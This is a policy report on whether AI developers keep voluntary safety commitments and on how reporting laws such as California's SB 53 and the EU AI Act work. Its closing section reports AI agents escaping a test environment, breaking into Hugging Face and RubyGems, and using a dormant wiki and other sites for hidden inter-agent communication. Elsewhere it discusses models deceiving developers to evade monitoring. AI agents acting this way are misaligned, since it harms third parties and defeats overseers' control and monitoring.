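Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which gets full marks in the tables but is listed among the zeros in the text. Counting Palantir's marks raises the average for weights to 23%, but the overall average rounds to 53% either way. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They averaged 92% on watermarking, but those that make no audio or image models mostly received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

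### What such scores can show

A company that scores zero for weight security may still protect its weights well and say nothing because a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that seven of the eight commitments did not promise publication. They reply that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could presumably have disclosed something safely. That is reasonable, but the scores still measure only whether a company has publicly shown that it kept its commitments.

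The commitment on public reporting is a fairer test because companies promised to publish. They averaged 64% on it. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. The other 11 could argue that they kept their promise, because on a narrow reading it required them to publish very little. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September text covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Some signatories also barely develop models.

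The scoring was generous elsewhere too. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. An indicator can also record that a company has a red team without showing whether the team is effective.

The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have satisfied the same 25 indicators without signing. Somebody would have had to ask the companies what they were doing differently, and the White House set up no system for that. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, future signatories publish a report listing the actions they took for each part of it.

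These results describe the end of 2024, and the leading developers have since replaced the models in the study. The closest update is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven reviewers graded nine developers on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each received a C, and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed. However, the reviewers judged safety practices in general, not the White House promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. A C from this panel is therefore hard to compare with a 77% from Wang and colleagues.

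### Openness over three years

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has followed companies for longer, and each edition scores them on 100 indicators. These mostly cover information that no company promised to disclose, such as the energy used in training, so the index measures how much companies disclose voluntarily more than whether they keep their promises.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
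|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, searches for six | 41 | 95 |

Disclosure rose in 2024 partly because researchers asked companies for it. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they invited companies to submit reports and published the ones they received, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Companies still disclosed most where it was least burdensome to them, scoring best on subjects such as capabilities and basic facts about the model, which help customers to use it.

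The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators and, according to the official page of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, made several of them harder to meet. Secretive newcomers such as xAI, which scored 14, pulled down the average, but companies already in the index also fell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports drops of 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic, 6 for Google, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives Meta's scores as 60 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. Some of these drops must be due to the stricter criteria, and some to companies that stopped cooperating, such as Anthropic and Mistral, which submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

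The clearest evidence of a retreat, which does not depend on the Index's scoring, comes from AI21 Labs. The company published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025, though it remained one of the most open companies in the Index. No law required it to keep publishing them. A 2026 edition of the Index does not seem to have appeared, and in October Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results as the latest.

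Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Index and the White House study, and the two share a method, so the results are not fully independent.

### The Seoul safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they called for a specific document by a set deadline. As Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains, each company agreed to publish a framework stating the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The details were due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

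The original 16 signatories grew to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 eventually published a framework:

- **Published:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Published something narrower:** IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.
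- **Had not published:** 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI.

At least two of the 12 companies were late. When METR compiled an earlier version of its list, Nvidia had not published a framework and xAI had only a draft. xAI said in February 2025 that it would finish its framework within three months, but it took until August. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

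Publishing on time was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded just after the deadline that most of the original signatories had not fully kept it. The group named Mistral, xAI and Meta, although Meta had published a framework. The published documents also differ in what they cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophes.

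Still, 12 out of 20 is a respectable result for a promise that nobody could enforce, and the 12 include all the leading American developers. Naming a document and a date probably helped, because outsiders could see who had missed the deadline, which they can't do with a promise to "advance privacy".

The governments that had received the promises did little to follow up on them. France renamed the Paris meeting an "AI Action Summit" and shifted its focus to investment. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, companies presented their safety frameworks outside the venue, at hotel events that participants had hastily arranged. In Bovens's terms, the companies had an account to give, but the governments that made up the forum had lost interest. A watchdog group and a nonprofit tracked compliance instead, and neither could demand an explanation from a company that had published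 nothing.

### Models that arrived before their safety reports

The White House commitments called for a report with each significant new model. Before the reporting laws applied, developers released several prominent models without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published its safety report, called a model card, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its equivalent, a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

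Each company had some defence. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, so OpenAI could argue that they did not apply to GPT-4.1. xAI never signed those commitments, and its Seoul promise to be open about how it managed risk did not clearly require a report on launch day. Google's defence, that its model was "experimental", is weaker because the public could already use the model, and a safety report is most useful to people before they start using it.

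These lapses did no known harm, and a delay of a few weeks may be minor, but the lapses matter because the companies decided for themselves, after making the promise, whether a model was experimental or advanced enough to need a report. A law that defines its terms badly can leave the same room for interpretation, but a court can then settle what the terms mean.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

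Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any law required one. The policy set out which safeguards models would need at each level of capability. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment as covering deployment too.

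On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained this commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

1. The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
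2. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States favoured competitiveness over safety.
3. One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers, which called that standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic also cited competition. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In an interview cited in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

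Supporters of mandatory reporting had predicted roughly this, that a company would withdraw a safety promise once keeping it became a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence for their view because the company had done so much to promote such promises. It had hoped to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copied its policy, and to some extent they did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, but those frameworks did not make it safe for Anthropic to stop development alone.

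In Anthropic's favour, the company changed the policy openly and before reaching the capability levels that worried it most, so it withdrew the promise without having broken it. It explained the change at length, keeps earlier versions of the policy online, and published marked-up changes with the three further revisions it made by the end of May. Ambiguous thresholds would also be a problem for a legislature, since a law that orders a pause at a certain level of danger needs a test that can detect that level.

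The new policy promises more disclosure than the old one. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, although it said that its models at the time did not require it. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress towards them. The risk reports are supposed to describe any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry. Under the old policy, a large enough gap would have required the company to stop, not just report the gap. Outsiders may therefore learn more than before but have less to hold Anthropic to.

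The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Despite withdrawing its pledge, Anthropic came first in the institute's ranking.

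### Why some companies do better

In the White House study, the best results came from early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. The two groups included almost all the same companies.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023, Forum members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 74% |
| Signed July 2023, not in the Forum | Inflection | 37% |
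| Signed September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
| Signed July 2024 | Apple | 13% |

Inflection is the only company that can help separate the effect of signing early from that of Forum membership. It signed early, stayed outside the Forum and scored no better than the later signatories, which is weak evidence against early signature as a cause. But most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft in 2024, so its low score may have had nothing to do with being outside the Forum.

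Size alone does not explain much. Apple and Nvidia are both among the largest companies in the world, but Apple scored 13% and Nvidia 50%. Wang and colleagues think the first signatories' ordinary business was closer to what the commitments described, which seems the most likely explanation. A company that trains frontier models already has red teams and something to write in a safety report, whereas a promise to guard unreleased weights means little to a company that mostly uses other people's models. If so, the high scores partly reflect how well the promises suited the companies, and are weaker evidence of how hard the companies tried to keep them.

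Forum membership is less closely connected with openness in general. The five members in the 2025 Transparency Index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. The top three were IBM and two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses, so business customers may reward some kinds of openness, though Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and finished well behind them. Companies that wrote their own reports for the Index also scored considerably higher, so effort accounts for some of the differences.

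The prospect of regulation probably matters too. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. In the Transparency Index, companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they revealed more about how people may use their models. Signing was voluntary, however, so the signatories may have scored higher because companies that were already more open were more likely to sign.

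Mistral does not fit this explanation well. It is based in France, under the most extensive AI law of any major market, yet it finished last in the institute's ranking and near the bottom of the Transparency Index. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. That may be true of the institute's grades, but it does not easily explain Mistral's low position in the Transparency Index, where developers of open models were more transparent on average.

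The timing also suggests that the prospect of regulation does little to protect promises that the coming laws leave out. The leading developers that were expanding their safety frameworks were also weakening their promises to pause. Lawmakers in California and the EU were about to require published frameworks, but no law was about to require a pause.

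## What reporting laws require and how they have worked so far

Reporting laws mostly require what leading developers were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply to frontier developers. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired.

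### What SB 53 makes developers publish

SB 53 covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the training into stages. Developers have extra duties if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

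The main extra duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the legislature's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the law sets no particular standards for any of these subjects. A developer could therefore comply by describing a weak approach to all ten and following it.

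The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder. The definition excludes harm to chatbot users' mental health, however many users it affects.

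Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it is released. Those below the revenue threshold need only give the release date, the languages, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include all this in the system card that most of them already publish.

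Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, for a penalty of up to $1 million depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed a serious incident would break the law but could not be fined under it. It might still be penalized under California's general statute against unlawful business practices.

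### Which incidents count

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

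A developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form requires the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

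This definition is so narrow that the first category would not apply if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody was hurt. The law's whistleblower protections use a broader definition that also covers thefts that cause property damage. According to the committee's analysis, one of the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents was to limit several categories, including this one, to incidents that result in harm.

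The law's limits mattered within seven months. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said that the event did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI then proposed an amendment. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as wanting developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A definition based on such conduct would cover many events in which nobody dies.

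Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized annual summary. As a result, the public could not tell in early December 2026 how many incident reports California had received, or whether it had received any. ARI noted that these reports are filed privately when it argued that SB 53's transparency was insufficient. Secrecy is easier to defend for a security hole that a company has not yet fixed than for the number of reports, which the state could publish every month without helping an attacker.

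### Models that only the company uses

A developer may use a new model internally for months before selling it. SB 53 requires a public report only when the developer makes the model available to others, and sharing it with outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. The law deals with models still inside the company in two other ways.

The published framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked this provision to growing concern about AI systems that evade their controls. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. An earlier draft would have made internal-use assessments public. Under the final law, the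 summaries are confidential, and within the office only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

Outsiders have only the framework, which may not tell them much. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's risk processes apply to models it has released and "in some cases internally", but that phrase doesn't identify which internal models OpenAI assesses. State officials may be able to tell from the summaries if OpenAI has done the assessments.

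### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Providers must generally keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and give information to businesses that build on the models. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

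The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and there is no revenue test. The lower threshold covers more models, including some that may be fairly harmless, a drawback of broad definitions that Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns about. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

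A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to do these things. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a developer gives the AI Office its safety framework and, before releasing a model, a detailed report on the risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. Signatories promise the public only summaries, and only so far as publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can also hold signatories to a standard, because the code commits them to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which in a passage quoted by METR (2025) means one that goes beyond best practice. European officials can therefore object that a framework is too weak, whereas California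 can object only that a company left something out, misdescribed it or failed to follow it.

The code's incident rules are also broader. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights, so a developer would have five days to tell EU regulators about the theft that it would not have to report in California.

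Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete or misleading information. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short for most investigations to end in a fine.

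### New York and the states that followed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments made it similar to California's SB 53. The largest difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and report each year, whereas California gave the work to its existing emergency agency and attorney general.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | RAISE Act |
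|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Threshold for the fullest duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

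*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds outside audits. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, which would give the three states considerable influence over national practice. This is plausible for published documents, since a company gains little from writing a separate framework for each state, but less likely for confidential incident reports, which a company can easily send to one state and not another.

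### Two executive orders

The United States had a national reporting duty before any of these state laws. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government direct industry for national security. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The reports were not public. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. He could do so without a vote in Congress because the duty came from an executive order.

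Trump issued his own order on frontier models in June 2026. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes it as adopting a voluntary safety standard similar to the states' approach. The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

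The government's actions soon made it doubtful that participation was voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the resulting system works like licensing. A developer that has seen a rival lose its most advanced models for nearly three weeks has good reason to hand over its own when officials ask.

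In Bovens's terms, the federal government has become a powerful forum, able to question developers and impose heavier consequences than California can. But nobody else has much information to judge by. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers cannot look up what they must disclose, and the public cannot find out why officials held back one model and allowed another. SB 53 is weaker, but anyone can read its text and see when a company has published nothing.

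### What developers publish now

No study seems to have systematically compared what developers disclosed before and after these laws came into force. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index dates from December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. The available evidence, which consists of individual documents, suggests modest changes.

The leading American companies already had safety frameworks, so the laws mainly led them to write additional ones. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework it prepares under the EU code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the code requires signatories to assess. OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework has no separate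 category for loss of control, so the EU code probably led the company to write about a danger that its own framework had treated differently.

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk levels for it. For loss of control, it describes three tiers but says most of this scheme may change substantially. The highest tier is a model that outperforms the best human experts and can evade monitoring undetected. These admissions are more candid than most of the first Hiroshima reports, but they leave a regulator little to enforce.

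The legal status of reports on individual models has changed more than their content. Google and xAI each delayed a safety report by weeks in 2025. A large developer that did so today with a model above California's computing threshold would risk a penalty. It could still argue that a model fell below the threshold, and outsiders would struggle to check because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

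Training data is a clearer case of new disclosure. AB 2013, another California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary covering twelve topics, such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the company collected it. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries even though the state had not yet enforced the law. The summaries are general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might learn of a dataset to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

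### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracked the Seoul promises, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 twice. These disputes are the best available test of the law, which lets companies write their own rules.

The earlier one concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the group's argument that the Preparedness Framework required a model with this rating to have special safeguards against deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

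OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

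OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but it announced that interpretation when it released the model that depended on it. A company can avoid SB 53's duty to justify a change publicly by calling the change a clarification, unless the attorney general sues. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and could not confirm or deny any investigation.

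The September complaint alleged at least three violations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not assign the models any of the risk tiers in the new Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had instead assessed them under the Preparedness Framework. The company said it was confident it complied, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements.

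For cyberattacks, the omission may be mostly a difference in labels. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the older framework, and its description of that rating closely resembles the top cyber tier in the newer one. But for loss of control, the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent assessment that could replace the missing tier.

OpenAI might also argue that it never promised a tier for every model, because its framework says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But the framework also says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results; if it did not, it seems to have departed from its framework. Only someone with access to OpenAI's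 internal records could tell which happened, and whether some other part of the system card was enough to meet the publication requirement.

The law may also be weaker when a company has two frameworks, a cautious one that the state can enforce and a more ambitious one that stays voluntary. In February the Midas Project treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding. OpenAI has since designated the newer document as its framework under SB 53 and says that the older one covers practices that sometimes go beyond legal requirements. A breach of the older framework alone would now probably be harder to punish, unless OpenAI had also made a misleading statement about it.

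No authority appears to have taken public action on either complaint. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July break-in and related conduct, but this first major case against a frontier developer in the state seems to rest on laws that are older and more general than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 permits such claims because its duties add to a company's other obligations.

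### Challenges under the First Amendment

A company can also challenge a reporting law in court as compelled speech. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the trade-secret and vagueness arguments mainly threaten AB 2013, while a broad ruling on speech could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

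The outcome of xAI's First Amendment challenge to AB 2013, California's AI training disclosure law, depends largely on how strictly the judges examine it. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, while California wants the most lenient standard, which requires only a reasonable purpose. The trial judge chose a test between the two and refused in March 2026 to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the reasoning that AB 2013 regulates commercial speech because it gives the public information for choosing between competing models. xAI appealed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company at a hearing on November 18. They had published no decision ten days later.

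Another ruling by the same appeals court may be a better guide to SB 53's prospects. On November 9 the court considered two California climate laws. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), it let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it found that the state probably violates the First Amendment by requiring them to report supply-chain emissions and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk and their response to it.

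SB 53 imposes both kinds of duty. Incident dates and test scores resemble emissions figures, while an assessment of catastrophic risk and the company's response to it is more like the climate-risk report that the court blocked. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI developer describes dangers from its own product, whereas a climate-risk report describes how a changing climate might affect the company's finances. Even so, if a court extended the ruling to AI, California could still require developers to report facts but not to provide the explanation and justification on which accountability depends.

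No developer seems to have challenged SB 53 itself. Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI now wants to strengthen it, so neither is likely to sue. But one hostile company could still bring a case, and xAI has shown that it is willing to sue.

### Whether Congress will replace the state laws

State reporting laws can also lose their force through federal action. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". Six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) found no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

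An act of Congress would be a greater threat, since SB 53 yields to federal law under its own terms. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationally and override certain state laws on AI development for three years. Depending on the final wording, developers might face much the same duties under a federal regulator, or lighter duties that states could not add to. Members of both parties criticized a bipartisan House draft that month, apparently this one. Neither it nor the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, whose audit requirement OpenAI supports, had become law by the end of November. If the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027, both would have to start again in the next one.

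SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then follow that rule instead. This would spare companies duplicate reports without lowering the standard, but no federal reporting law exists yet for the office to designate.

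## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Over the next four months, the public heard about dozens of other cases in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. Developers disclosed many of these cases voluntarily, journalists and other outsiders exposed some, and California learned of more through legal compulsion while investigating OpenAI.

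### The July break-in

Hugging Face's investigators traced the agents' activity to July 9–13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company told the public about the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which model powered it.

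OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". On August 26 it published a longer account that attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model with reduced safeguards. It also commissioned and published an independent report.

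Hugging Face may have had a legal duty to notify customers whose data the agents had reached, but nothing appears to have required it to publish its findings. Pho reported that the state considered the attack below SB 53's threshold, so the law did not require OpenAI to report it. The EU's rules may not have applied, since they cover models on the European market and the main model involved was unreleased.

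Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to send the state a report that the public could not read. Voluntary disclosure was faster in this case and gave the public far more information. But OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident secret once Hugging Face had published its findings and contacted law enforcement, so the episode is weak evidence that the company would have disclosed it unprompted.

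### Incidents that outsiders reported first

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials knew but had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI had more freedom to stay silent in this case. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised to develop criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that fell short of a breach.

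The agents had used the wiki as a bulletin board for other agents. They had also used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication, according to another Reuters report carried by The Standard.

OpenAI's explanation may have been sincere, since messages on an abandoned site probably hurt nobody. But hundreds of agents had coordinated the July attack, so earlier signs of agents finding their own ways to communicate were clearly relevant. OpenAI seems to have accepted this quickly. Its first set of incident reports, published later in September, included cases of agents using websites and software repositories to communicate.

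In another case like the wiki's, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it publicly.

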